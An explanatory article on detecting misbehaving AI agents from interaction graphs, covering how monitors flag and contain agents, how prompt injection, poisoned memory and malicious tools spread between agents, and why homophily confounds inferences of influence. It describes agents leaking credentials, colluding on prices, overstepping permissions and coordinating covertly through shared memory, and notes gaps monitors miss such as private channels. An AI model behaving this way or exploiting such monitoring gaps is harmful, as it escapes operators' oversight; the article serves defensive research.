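# Inferring misbehaving AI agents from their interaction graphs, and avoiding guilt by association

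## Interaction graphs, monitors and flags

AI agents increasingly work in groups. They send each other messages, hand over subtasks and sometimes pay each other. An interaction graph records these dealings, with a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that have dealt with each other. Agents that share an edge are neighbours. Operators and researchers use these graphs to look for misbehaving agents. A monitor flags an agent when it classifies the agent as suspect, whatever happens to the agent next.

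Guilt by association means flagging an agent because of its link to a known bad agent, without any evidence of its own conduct. The inference is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong, depending on how the two agents came to be linked, what the logs captured, and how many honest agents have similar links.

### Agents, pipelines and open networks

An LLM agent is a large language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts: code that turns the model's text into actions, code that feeds the results back, connections to outside tools, and some form of memory. Many agents run in a loop. The model writes a plan, the software carries out one step and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next step. Because the model produces only text, queries,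 emails and payments all pass through the surrounding software, so operators put their logging there.

Companies connect agents for much the same reasons that they have departments. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an HR agent processing a new hire has to work with an IT agent that provides access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. One organisation configures all three and decides what each may do.

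The most rigid of these systems are fixed pipelines. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied an email assistant of roughly this kind, in which a tool brings in new mail, a classifier agent sorts it, and the mail then goes to a summarizer or to a responder that drafts a reply. The designer set the permitted routes in advance, so a link between two agents reflects the designer's choice and reveals almost nothing about either agent's character. In looser systems, an orchestrator agent picks helpers as the task unfolds.

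In an open network, agents find their own partners. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a common standard for this. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent publishes a "card" listing its skills at a fixed web path, and another company's agent can read the card and delegate work to it without any earlier contact. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source test market in which customer and business agents have five actions: search for a partner, send a text message, propose an order, pay, and receive replies. Links in such a market depend partly on what the agents do, so homophily can arise, which is the tendency of similar agents to become linked.

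### From logs to a graph

He et al. describe how to convert agents' activity into a graph. Hooks in the agent software emit events, which a program turns into nodes and edges. Each node is an agent or a tool, and an agent's node includes its system prompt, role and declared capabilities. Each edge points from sender to receiver and records the time and content of the exchange, such as the message text, the arguments passed to a tool or the response.

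A static graph, built from the system's configuration, contains every route the design allows. A separate dynamic graph records what happened in a given run.

Direction shows who could have affected whom. Time stamps rule out some explanations, since a message cannot have caused misconduct that came before it. Content matters most. He and colleagues staged two attacks on the email assistant along a route that ordinary mail also takes, so the shape of the graph alone could not separate them from normal traffic. Signs of the attacks included instructions hidden in an email and an unauthorised recipient address.

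The choice of what counts as an edge also matters, more than it might seem. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a good test case because several teams turned its public records into graphs. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, drew an edge whenever one agent replied to another. The first three and a half days gave 5,981 agents and 70,145 directed edges. On average, an agent replied to 11.7 others and received replies from 11.7, but the median agent replied to only one, since a few very active agents wrote most of the replies.

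*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) built two graphs from twelve days of data. One linked commenters to the agents whose posts they commented on. The other linked any two agents that had posted in the same sub-forum. Because most agents had posted in the one big general forum, this second graph had about 32 million edges among 10,191 agents, an average of roughly 6,300 neighbours each. A rule like "flag the neighbours of a known scammer" would pick out a handful of agents in the first graph and more than half the network in the second.

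Then there are the edges that never make it into the graph:

- **Truncated records.** Moltbook's interface gave Price and colleagues at most 100 comments per post, so the busiest posts lost the most edges. It also gave vote totals without the voters' names.
- **Private channels.** The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 4,060 private conversations between agents in it. A graph of public replies contains none of them.
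- **Common owners.** The same database listed about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. Two agents with no edge between them may still take orders from one person.
- **Other operators' agents.** A2A treats the agent at the far end as opaque. The client gets a card, a task ID and a series of status updates, but no view of the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.
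- **Shared memory.** One agent can write a false entry in a common ledger and another can act on it several rounds later, though neither ever messaged the other.

He et al. handle the shared-memory case by making the ledger a separate node. This recovers the route, but with the drawback that all agents using the ledger are now two steps from each other.

### Acting alone, turned by others, or acting together

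Misbehaviour here means conduct such as leaking data, misusing a tool, spreading falsehoods or rigging a price. An agent is honest if it does none of this, whatever goes on inside the model.

Some agents misbehave without any involvement from their neighbours, for example when a badly written prompt, a model error or an outsider's tampering leads an agent to overstep its permissions.

Some misbehaving agents start out honest and change because of what other agents send them. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent infected at round *k* if it is not under the attacker's direct control and its answer passed a check at the start but fails the check at round *k*. An attacker is an agent that someone compromised or instructed to do harm from the outset. When Zhou and colleagues defended only against attackers and left infected agents in place, attack success after three rounds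 was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for malicious tools than when they treated both groups. Their method replaces attackers, but it corrects infected agents' replies and lets those agents continue.

Finally, agents can misbehave together, as when sellers agree to keep a price high. Each message may look ordinary by itself, and the harm comes from the arrangement. A graph seems most useful in these cases, although an agent that heard the proposal and refused it also has an edge to the proposer.

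An agent with an edge to a misbehaving agent could be a bystander, a victim or an accomplice, and a monitor cannot tell which from the edge alone.

### What a flag leads to, and how often it is wrong

The mildest response to a flag is to have a human or automated reviewer read the agent's logs. A stronger response is to restrict the agent by withdrawing some of its tools, filtering its messages or capping its spending. The strongest is to remove the agent from service.

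AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes in detail how to remove an agent. Once an anomaly passes a set severity, software saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations. It then blocks all of the agent's credentials and notifies dependent workflows so that they can switch to a fallback. Restoring the agent requires approval from more than one person. Containment is meant to happen within minutes, because waiting for a human could leave a harmful agent running for hours. That seems sensible if the flag is correct, but a mistaken flag cuts off an honest agent mid-task and forces everything that relied on it to reroute. Mistakenly sending an agent for review wastes only some of a reviewer's time, so evidence that justifies a review may not justify removal.

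We can measure how good a monitor's flags are. Suppose a monitor watches 100 agents, 20 of which misbehave. It flags 24 agents, and 16 of those misbehave.

- The **base rate** is the share of all monitored agents that misbehave: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The **true positive rate** is the share of misbehaving agents that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest agents that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
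- **Precision** is the share of flagged agents that do misbehave: 16 of 24, or about 67%.

The last two are easy to confuse. This monitor flags one honest agent in ten, but a third of its flags are on honest agents.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the cut-off. Researchers often evaluate the scores by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random misbehaving agent scores above a random honest one. Two misbehaving agents and three honest ones can be paired in six ways, and if the misbehaving agent scores higher in five of those pairs, AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, which depends heavily on the base rate, AUROC does not depend on it.

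The running example is a larger network of 1,000 agents with ten contacts each, which makes 5,000 edges if every contact is mutual. Ten agents misbehave and 990 are honest, so the base rate is 1%. That figure is a round number, not a measurement. Ten contacts is not far from the Moltbook average that Holtz found, though real networks spread their contacts much less evenly. The example does not yet specify where the ten misbehaving agents sit in the graph or how they came to misbehave.

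### Products and guidance in 2026

According to *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026. It analyzes an agent's logs one session at a time. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers: lightweight statistical models pick out unusual sessions, a second analysis evaluates those sessions and generates an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent that calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue, which is an odd pattern even though no call fails and the agent breaks no explicit rule.

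Nothing in Google's description suggests that the service uses an agent's neighbours as evidence. The data format that Google Cloud publishes for a finding has fields for the session's confidence score from 0 to 1, the detectors that fired and the invocations concerned, but none for other agents' records. The closest feature is a detector for cascading failures, but it too looks for anomalous events, in this case faults and loops spreading across workflows. Google does not list every input to its first-layer models, so they could use some relational signal. The service also does not discover agents that run outside Google's Agent Runtime or lack the required logging, so it may miss a monitored agent's partners.

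AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* comes closer to using the graph. It recommends recording message rates, workflow frequencies, response times, error rates for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate with each other, all during normal operation. Departures from that baseline then trigger an alert and an investigation. The companion guidance on containment adds baselines suited to each agent's job, such as outbound email volume for a support agent or commands executed for a coding agent. It warns that anomaly detection without baselines produces too many false positives.

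But a change in an agent's traffic is different evidence from a link to a misbehaving agent. The AWS scheme could raise an alert when an agent suddenly contacts one it has not dealt with before, even if the new contact is honest. It would not raise one merely because an agent has a steady, long-standing link to another that steals.

Systems that spread suspicion from one agent to another along the edges of an interaction graph are, for now, mostly research prototypes. *G-Safeguard* (2025) estimates each agent's probability of being under attack, partly from the information flowing between agents, and then intervenes on the high-risk ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a "guilt-by-association principle", under which finding an infected agent makes it more likely that there is an attacker in its immediate neighbourhood.

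## Why linked agents behave alike

Two linked agents can misbehave in the same way without one having influenced the other. Researchers on human networks have long worried about inferring influence from similar behavior. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" In their example, Ian and Joey are friends, and Ian might answer yes for several reasons.

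Joey might inspire Ian by example, or infect him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. Both are **influence**, because something about Joey changes what Ian does. Between AI agents, a persuasive message is like Joey's example, and a message with a hidden instruction that the receiving model obeys without being persuaded is like the parasite.

The two may instead be friends because both already enjoyed jumping off bridges. This is **manifest homophily**, where the behaviour of interest created the link. Routing by role can link agents in the same way. An orchestrator puts two bulk-email agents in one workflow because both send bulk email, and a monitor looking for bulk email then finds a linked pair that looks suspicious.

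Perhaps they met at a thrill-seeking club with a public membership list. The link then comes from **homophily on a second observed trait**, which is correlated with jumping but distinct from it. Similarly, a company might group its agents by base model, which is named in the configuration, and one of those models might be more likely to leak secrets.

In another version they met through a shared love of roller-coasters. Both have a thrill-seeking temperament that nobody recorded, which explains why they like roller-coasters, why they became friends and why they both jumped. This is **latent homophily**. A shared system prompt can have the same effect when the monitor cannot read it, for instance if one owner privately tells several agents to befriend each other and promote a scam. Whether a trait is latent depends on what the monitor can access. A company can observe which base model its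 own agents use, but usually not which one an outside partner uses.

Finally, Ian and Joey may both jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, and jumping is safer than staying. This is a **common cause**. For agents, the equivalent is a poisoned tool or document that both of them read. A shared model or prompt is also a common cause, unless it helped create the link between the agents, in which case it is homophily.

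These differences matter in practice. Shalizi and Thomas point out that restraining Joey also tends to keep Ian from jumping if Joey influences him, but does nothing for Ian otherwise.

### Two agents leak the same credential

Suppose agents A and B exchange messages regularly. On Monday A posts a database password to an outside address, and on Tuesday B posts the same password to the same address. Each of the five explanations can produce this record, even though the edge between the agents, the order of events and the identical content seem to point to A as the source.

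| Explanation | What happened | Does B still leak if A was never there? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | A's message talked or tricked B into posting the password | No | Block the message, isolate A and clear B's memory of it |
| Manifest homophily | Both agents have the job of publishing configuration files, passwords included, and the orchestrator linked them for that job | Yes | Change what the job allows |
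| Homophily on a second observed trait | The company teamed up agents that run on one model, and that model pastes passwords into bug reports | Yes | Fix or replace the model wherever the configuration lists it |
| Latent homophily | One owner's private prompt told both agents to work together and to send passwords out | Yes | Find the owner and every other agent with that prompt |
| Common cause | Both agents read a poisoned setup guide | Yes | Withdraw the guide and check everyone who opened it |

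Removing A distinguishes influence from the other four explanations. To tell those four apart, the operator has to change something else, such as the prompt or the guide, and see whether B's conduct changes.

Removing A on Monday night may be too late, because B could already have the instruction in memory. B would then still leak on Tuesday, even though A had influenced it.

In another case, B has the password only because A passed it on during ordinary work. This leak would not have happened without A, but A did not change how B behaves, and B will leak the next password it receives. A monitor would therefore be wrong to conclude that removing A fixed the problem.

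Shared memory can make it hard to tell influence from common cause. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that shared a writable store but were not told it was shared or instructed to collaborate. They coordinated through it anyway, though this depended on the model and on an ordinary line in the instructions. One model coordinated in 50 of 50 test worlds when reminded to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 without the reminder. If A wrote the entry that B acted on, A influenced B indirectly, whereas if an outsider planted the entry and both agents read it, the entry is a common cause. The interaction graph may look the same in both cases, so the operator needs to know who wrote to the store.

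### Alike without exchanging a word

How strong are common causes among AI agents? Quite strong, it turns out, and copies of a single model are the clearest case.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on each other's hints. In their version, each player followed one of two hint conventions without announcing which. Language models read the public transcript of the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred every player's convention. The researchers sampled each model four times per game, and the copies never communicated.

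Hints were the only evidence about a player's convention, and a single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 misread about 11% of the players who had received one. Three copies were all wrong about the same player 9% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.15% expected if they made their mistakes independently. When one copy misread a player, the other three all misread that player too in 78% of cases.

The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, misread 32% of these players, and three copies of it failed together on 16%. Switching to the stronger model cut individual errors by about two thirds but joint errors by less than half. The mistakes that remain in an accurate model are largely ones that every copy makes.

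Copies also fail together because they read the same transcript, and some transcripts would mislead almost any reader. Teams of different Claude models still failed together 7.5% of the time, not far below the 9% for copies of Opus 5.5. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how often copies should fail together based only on how hard each player was to read and how accurate the model was. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as estimated, while copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini did not exceed the estimate. Most of the joint failure therefore came from difficulty, though in the more accurate systems the model itself added to it.

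The common cause of similar behavior can be as trivial as a random identifier in the agents' prompts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four and asked each one whether to join an activity. The group did best if a third of its members joined, and the agents could not communicate. When all four GPT-6 Sol agents saw the same random identifier, 91% of groups were unanimous, against 19% expected from independent choices. Without an identifier, 39% were unanimous, close to the expected 33%, so identical prompts alone did not explain the result. The model behaved as if it read the identifier as a number and joined when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

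Ezaki and colleagues then told the agents explicitly to choose at random and independently of each other. Unanimity fell to 61%, still far above the 18% expected. The four agents had no secret channel, but an observer who repeatedly saw them make the same choice would probably suspect one.

Models from different vendors can also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which were built by three separate companies, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one possible explanation. Some of the answers may also have leaked into that data, which would distort the correlations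 somewhat.

Communication can make agents behave even more alike. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares agents that answer questions separately with agents that answer in a chain or after a debate. Agents from one model family often succeeded and failed together even when they answered separately, and the chain and the debate often made their results more correlated. The correlations were much stronger on two tests of trivia and truthfulness than on three other benchmarks. So influence and common cause can operate together in one system, in proportions that depend on the task.

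### Similar at the start, or made similar?

Agents that can choose their links favour similar agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, grew networks of 1,500 members by adding one at a time. A language model playing each newcomer was given a single attribute, such as a political orientation, and a list of 10 or 50 existing members with their attributes and connection counts. It then chose two to five of them to connect to. The networks split into communities of similar members, most sharply when the attribute was politics or religion. Influence cannot explain this pattern, because the attributes were fixed and the newcomers had no history with anyone.

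Real platforms are harder to interpret because agents there both choose their contacts and keep interacting with them. Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X where every user is an LLM agent. The agents remember their past posts and can follow or unfollow each other, and most begin with a "backstory", a prompt that sets their personality. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They converted each agent's posts into an average embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings of two agents matched.

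Hashemi and Macy report that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents at the time the link formed, but the appendix shows that this figure is a ratio of similarities. For each month, they divided an agent's average similarity to the accounts it followed by its average similarity to those it did not follow. The ratio was above 1 in every month, which suggests homophily. But their similarity formula doesn't specify when the posts were made. If the averages include posts from after the follow, the 1.91 could partly reflect later convergence.

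The second finding is that the similarity between neighbours grew about sixfold over a year of being connected. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so matching backstories cannot be the whole explanation. Hashemi and Macy call this evidence "consistent with social influence" and describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

Similar agents can drift in the same direction without affecting each other. Two agents might run on the same model, each with a colourful backstory. As their memories fill up with their own posts, the backstories influence them less, and both agents drift towards the model's default topics and phrasing. They become more alike even if they never interact. Hashemi and Macy found that posts moved away from backstories over time and became easier for an AI-text detector to recognise. They attribute both changes to interaction with peers, but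 drift towards a common default would produce them too. Leaving out the backstory does not remove the model, the trending posts or any other input that the agents share.

Unfollowing may also contribute to the similarity. If agents drop accounts they no longer resemble, the links that last a year will be between unusually similar agents, even if no agent has become more like the accounts it follows.

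There is no comparison with unlinked pairs that started out equally similar. Suppose similarity between neighbours rises from 0.05 to 0.30 (these numbers are invented). If the matched unlinked pairs rise by the same amount, there is no extra rise for influence to explain. If they reach only 0.10, influence might account for as much as 0.20 of the neighbours' rise. Neighbours' similarity grows sixfold in both cases, so that growth alone cannot show how much influence contributed.

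### Intense interaction, little adaptation

Evidence from Moltbook points the other way. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined every comment that an agent left on another agent's post, and compared the commenter's own posts from before and after the comment, for instance the 20 on either side. If the exchange had influenced the commenter, its later posts should have resembled the other agent's post more than its earlier ones did. As a baseline, the study repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. This controls for one kind of common cause, a topic that the whole site is discussing.

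The average change was about zero, close to the baseline. Agents moved away from the post they had commented on as often as they moved towards it. They also did not shift towards the kind of post that had earned them upvotes. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

This design rules out shared drift better than the one for Chirper.ai, but it also has limits. The data end on 8 February 2026, less than two weeks after the launch. An agent needs about 40 posts to fill two windows of 20, while the average author had written seven or eight. The test therefore relies on heavy posters, whose content also drifted least. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the 1.8 million comments, and at that volume a comment is weak evidence that the agent took in what it was replying to.

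The two studies also measured different kinds of exposure. A comment records a single encounter, whereas a follow on Chirper.ai can mean months of exposure, and influence may take that long to appear. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which tracks how masculine or feminine agents' writing appears in rolling eight-week windows, offers some support for this. At first, agents formed links with others who wrote similarly, and the estimated influence of peers was near zero. A modest influence emerged later.

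A longer study of Moltbook makes the sixfold growth look less impressive, because it shows that a community can become more uniform without any of its members changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 of its sub-forums over 100 days. Posts grew more alike in many of them, significantly so in 12, although eight became significantly more diverse. Agents that had been active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not converge. The increase in similarity came from newcomers, whose first posts already had a similarity of 0.47 to the sub-forum they joined, compared with 0.34 to a randomly chosen one. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

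Li, Han and colleagues could not see the agents' system prompts. Public profile descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers matched their sub-forum, and much of the rest may come from what owners wrote in private. If so, the match between newcomers and their sub-forums reflects latent homophily on a large scale.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), however, studied a month of Moltbook data on 148,000 agents in *MoltNet* and concluded that agents do respond to each other. After their most upvoted post, agents posted more and kept less closely to their stated personas. Later hostility was also more likely in threads that had early hostility. Neither result is conclusive. Agents' posts moved away from their personas over their first week anyway, so the change after a popular post could reflect the passage of time. And a provocative opening post can anger each replier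 separately, which would make it a common cause of their hostility.

Still, language models can be influenced. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compares models with human participants who saw their peers' opinions and could revise their own. The models followed their peers more closely than the humans did in 11 of 12 comparisons, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. The low influence on Moltbook seems to reflect the platform, or its first two weeks, more than a fixed property of AI agents.

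### When the monitor assumes contagion

A monitor designed around contagion treats the first bad agent as the source and its neighbours as exposed, and isolates the source to stop the spread. Because results differ between the platforms, an operator can't assume that contagion is as strong in one system as in another. The operator would have to measure its strength in each system against a baseline of unlinked agents, and even then the logs may not be enough, for reasons given in the next section.

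The platform studies also measured mostly topics and wording. An agent that doesn't pick up other agents' interest in philosophy may still obey an instruction hidden in a message, and Zhou and colleagues' infected agents did change after contact with an attacker. The Moltbook result is therefore a reason not to infer contagion from resemblance, but it doesn't rule out contagion in an attack.

An operator who guesses the wrong cause can end up investigating the wrong agents. In the running example of 1,000 agents with ten contacts each, suppose that the ten misbehaving agents all read the same poisoned document, and that their links had nothing to do with it. If the monitor catches one of them and traces its contacts, it finds ten suspects, most likely all honest. The document's access log would have included the other nine culprits. If the operator isolates the first agent and stops there,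 those nine continue to misbehave, and other agents can still open the document.

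## Why logs alone cannot separate homophily from influence

If an operator can't tell whether misconduct spread between two agents or came from a prompt they share, more logs will settle the question if the problem is a small sample. But the two causes can also produce exactly the same logs, in which case collecting more won't help distinguish them.

In the earlier example, agent A posted a password on Monday and agent B posted it on Tuesday. Suppose a monitor observes many linked pairs and sees that sequence in 5% of them and no leaks in the rest. B might be copying A, or one owner might have privately scheduled both posts. Both explanations produce the same record of links and leaks, so the monitor cannot distinguish them by adding more pairs.

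Statisticians would say that influence is not **identified** here. Shalizi and Thomas give the standard definition. Each process that could have generated the data implies one distribution of observable records. A quantity is identified if any two processes in which it has different values also imply different distributions.

### Hidden traits and the back-door path

Their main result is that when there is latent homophily, nobody can identify influence from observation alone without strong further assumptions. The argument uses four variables. X stands for an agent's lasting, unrecorded traits, such as a private prompt, and Z for its recorded traits. A is the link between an agent and its neighbour. Y is an agent's behaviour on a given day, such as whether it leaks.

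The premises are mild:

- The X of each agent affects whether the link forms.
- An agent's X affects its own behaviour, at least at some point.
- A neighbour's earlier behaviour can affect the agent only if the two have a link.

Shalizi and Thomas also let an agent's behaviour yesterday affect its behaviour today, but the result holds without that.

The neighbour's behaviour yesterday is evidence about the neighbour's X. Because linked agents tend to be alike, it is also evidence about the agent's X, which helps predict what the agent does today. The neighbour's past behaviour therefore predicts the agent's future behaviour even if the neighbour has no influence.

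A causal graph makes the problem easier to see. With an arrow from each cause to its effect, the two behaviours are connected like this:

neighbour's behaviour yesterday ← neighbour's X → link A ← agent's X → agent's behaviour today

Influence would be a separate arrow straight from the left end to the right end. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the roundabout connection a *back-door path*. Two of its arrows meet at the link, which makes the link a *collider*. A collider blocks a path until someone selects cases by it. The X of one agent carries no information about the X of another when a monitor picks the two at random, but it does when the monitor picks two linked agents, because similarity helped to create the link. A monitor that studies neighbours always selects by the link, so it opens the path. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent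 Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) calls a social network "a machine for creating selection bias".

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Half of all agents have a hidden prompt that makes them leak on a random 20% of days, and the others never leak. Two agents of the same kind link up with probability 3%, and two of different kinds with probability 1%. No agent influences another. The table gives the chance that an agent leaks today.

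| Agents considered | The other agent leaked yesterday | The other agent did not leak yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Any two agents, linked or not | 10% | 10% |
| Linked agents | 15% | 9.4% |
| Linked agents, where the agent itself did not leak yesterday | 14.1% | 8.3% |
| Linked agents, where the agent is known to have the hidden prompt | 20% | 20% |

The third row shows why controlling for past behaviour doesn't solve the problem. One quiet day is weak evidence that an agent lacks the prompt, so the neighbour's conduct still adds information. The gap disappears only in the last row, where the monitor knows X. Time order doesn't help either, because although the neighbour leaked first, both agents had their prompts before anyone leaked.

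Shalizi and Thomas check several other fixes, but the path stays open if links and traits change over time, if the analyst adds a third agent, or if every relationship is linear. For the linear case, they calculate the coefficient a regression would give for the neighbour's influence when there is none. It is the product of three strengths: how closely the neighbour's behaviour follows its trait, how alike the traits of linked agents are, and how closely the agent's behaviour follows its own trait. Strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 give a coefficient of 0.32. Because X is unobserved, an analyst can't rule out strengths that would produce whatever coefficient the regression gives.

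### The argument from one-way links

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, whose 2007 study suggested that obesity spreads between friends, used one-way friendships to address this problem. Suppose Irene names Joey as a friend, but Joey does not name Irene. If a new fast-food restaurant made both of them gain weight, each one's weight should predict the other's equally well. Christakis and Fowler found that the named friend's weight predicted the namer's better than the reverse, as we would expect if people are influenced by those they regard as friends. It is tempting to apply the same test to agent networks, which also have many one-way links. For example, one agent may read another's posts every day and never get a reply.

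Shalizi and Thomas built a simulation to see whether the asymmetry could appear without influence. Each of 400 people has a hidden trait between 0 and 1. Two people with the same trait have a 50% chance of being acquainted, which falls to about 5% for people at opposite ends of the scale. Everyone then names one acquaintance as a friend, with a mild preference for those near the middle. Each person's behaviour starts at a level set by the cube of their distance from the middle and rises over two further steps, faster for people with higher traits. Each step adds a little random noise, but nobody's behaviour affects anybody else's.

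Across 5,000 runs, each on a newly generated network, a regression meant to detect influence gave the named friend's earlier behaviour an average coefficient of 0.026 in predicting the namer's, against 0.002 in the reverse direction. The named friend's coefficient was the larger of the two in about 77% of runs, which is the pattern influence would produce.

In nearly a quarter of the runs, the difference ran in the opposite direction. But the usual significance test assumes that the difference centres on zero when there is no influence, and here it doesn't. Controlling for more of each person's past reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. Shalizi and Thomas say they did not choose the numbers to make the effect large.

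Two conditions together produce the asymmetry. First, people near the middle of a trait's range attract more nominations as friends, so in a one-way friendship the namer tends to have the more extreme trait. Shalizi (2010), in *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"*, gives the example of neo-conservative intellectuals who name as friends people with only a median taste for violent Norwegian black metal. Second, the relationship between trait and behaviour is nonlinear, so behaviour varies differently among extreme people than among moderate ones. Both conditions seem likely among AI agents. For example, a widely followed agent may well have a more conventional set-up than its followers.

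A very large asymmetry might still be good evidence of influence. Judging whether it is requires knowing how large an asymmetry homophily alone can produce, which Shalizi and Thomas leave as an open problem.

### Blaming a model for a habit that spread

Conversely, if a behaviour spreads along links between similar agents, a harmless trait they share can look like its cause.

In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, each person has a fixed trait with two possible values, and people with the same value are more likely to be linked. Each person also has a choice, red or black, initially set by a fair coin flip. At each step, a random person picks a random neighbour and almost always copies that neighbour's choice. The trait has no effect on the choice. Yet after a few hundred steps, the two trait groups tend to have different colours, and the trait has a statistically significant "effect"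 in a regression. In one run, this effect changed sign over time. In a matched network without homophily, the differences between the two groups were much smaller.

Suppose a company runs half its agents on model P and half on model Q, mostly in single-model teams. Neither model is inherently more likely to skip the confirmation step before a payment. A few agents skip it by chance, and their teammates pick up the habit from shared notes. A month later, 70% of the P agents skip the step and only 20% of the Q agents do. An analyst who counts several hundred agents as several hundred independent observations will see very strong evidence of a difference between the models and blame model P. But if the habit spread or disappeared team by team, there are only as many independent observations as teams, and Q could as easily have had the higher rate.

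Model P might still be at fault, since copies of one model share errors. Shalizi and Thomas recommend comparing the data with a "neutral model", an idea from evolutionary biology. The company would simulate copying on its actual interaction graph, with P and Q equally prone to the habit, and count how often a 50-point gap appears. If it appears in a third of the simulations, the gap is poor evidence against P.

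### Manski's reflection problem

Economists have a related problem that doesn't depend on hidden traits. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a 1991 working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1993, Manski asked whether data on behaviour can show that people respond to the average behaviour of their group.

In the simplest version, a person's expected behaviour *y* depends on the group's average behaviour *m* and on the person's own observed characteristic *z*:

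*y* = β*m* + γ*z*

Here β is the strength of the group's influence and γ is the direct effect of the characteristic. Because *m* is the average of the members' own behaviour, averaging both sides over a group in which everyone has the same *z* gives *m* = β*m* + γ*z*, and therefore *m* = γ*z*/(1 − β). So γ/(1 − β) can be estimated from the data, but β and γ can't be estimated separately.

Suppose that teams with permission to send outside email leak 10 more times per thousand tasks than teams without it. The permission might cause all 10 leaks directly, with no influence between teammates. Or it might cause only 5 directly, while influence adds half of the team's average leak rate to each agent's own, which brings the total to 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but if the operator fixes a single agent, its teammates will improve only if there is influence.

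Mixing the permissions evenly across all teams doesn't help, because every team has the same average and there is no variation to learn from. Manski concludes that the characteristics that define groups and those that affect behaviour have to be "moderately" related. The analyst also has to know in advance which group each person responds to. Data on school achievement, for example, can fit both the theory that students take after peers of the same ability and ethnicity and the theory that ability and ethnicity matter directly and peers don't. Manski calls this the *reflection problem* because the group average reflects the individual behaviour it is supposed to explain.

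Agent logs can avoid some of this difficulty because they record individual exchanges instead of group averages, and they have time stamps. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (Starck, 2026) shows how much the order of events can help when the decision is irreversible, such as a first leak. Agents that act later cannot have caused an earlier agent's decision. In one large network where the order is known and each member has a limited number of links, the analyst can separate peer effects from members' own characteristics and from shared circumstances, even if the peer effects differ between members.

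In a network where everyone is linked to everyone, however, even the order of moves can't distinguish strong influence from a high underlying rate without further assumptions. A single channel that all agents read is close to that case. Starck must also assume that links don't predict any unobserved factor in the timing of decisions. This assumes away latent homophily, so time stamps help with Manski's problem but not with Shalizi and Thomas's.

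### Recording what drives links or behaviour

The most direct solution is to observe enough of X to close the back-door path. An analyst can do this by recording either every trait that affects links or every trait that affects the behaviour.

It is hard to control for every trait that affects both ties and behavior, though. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues on how users of an instant-messaging service took up a new product. The study matched users on 46 characteristics before comparing those whose contacts had adopted the product with those whose contacts had not. The matching was careful, but the effect of any other trait that influenced both friendships and adoption would still be counted as contagion.

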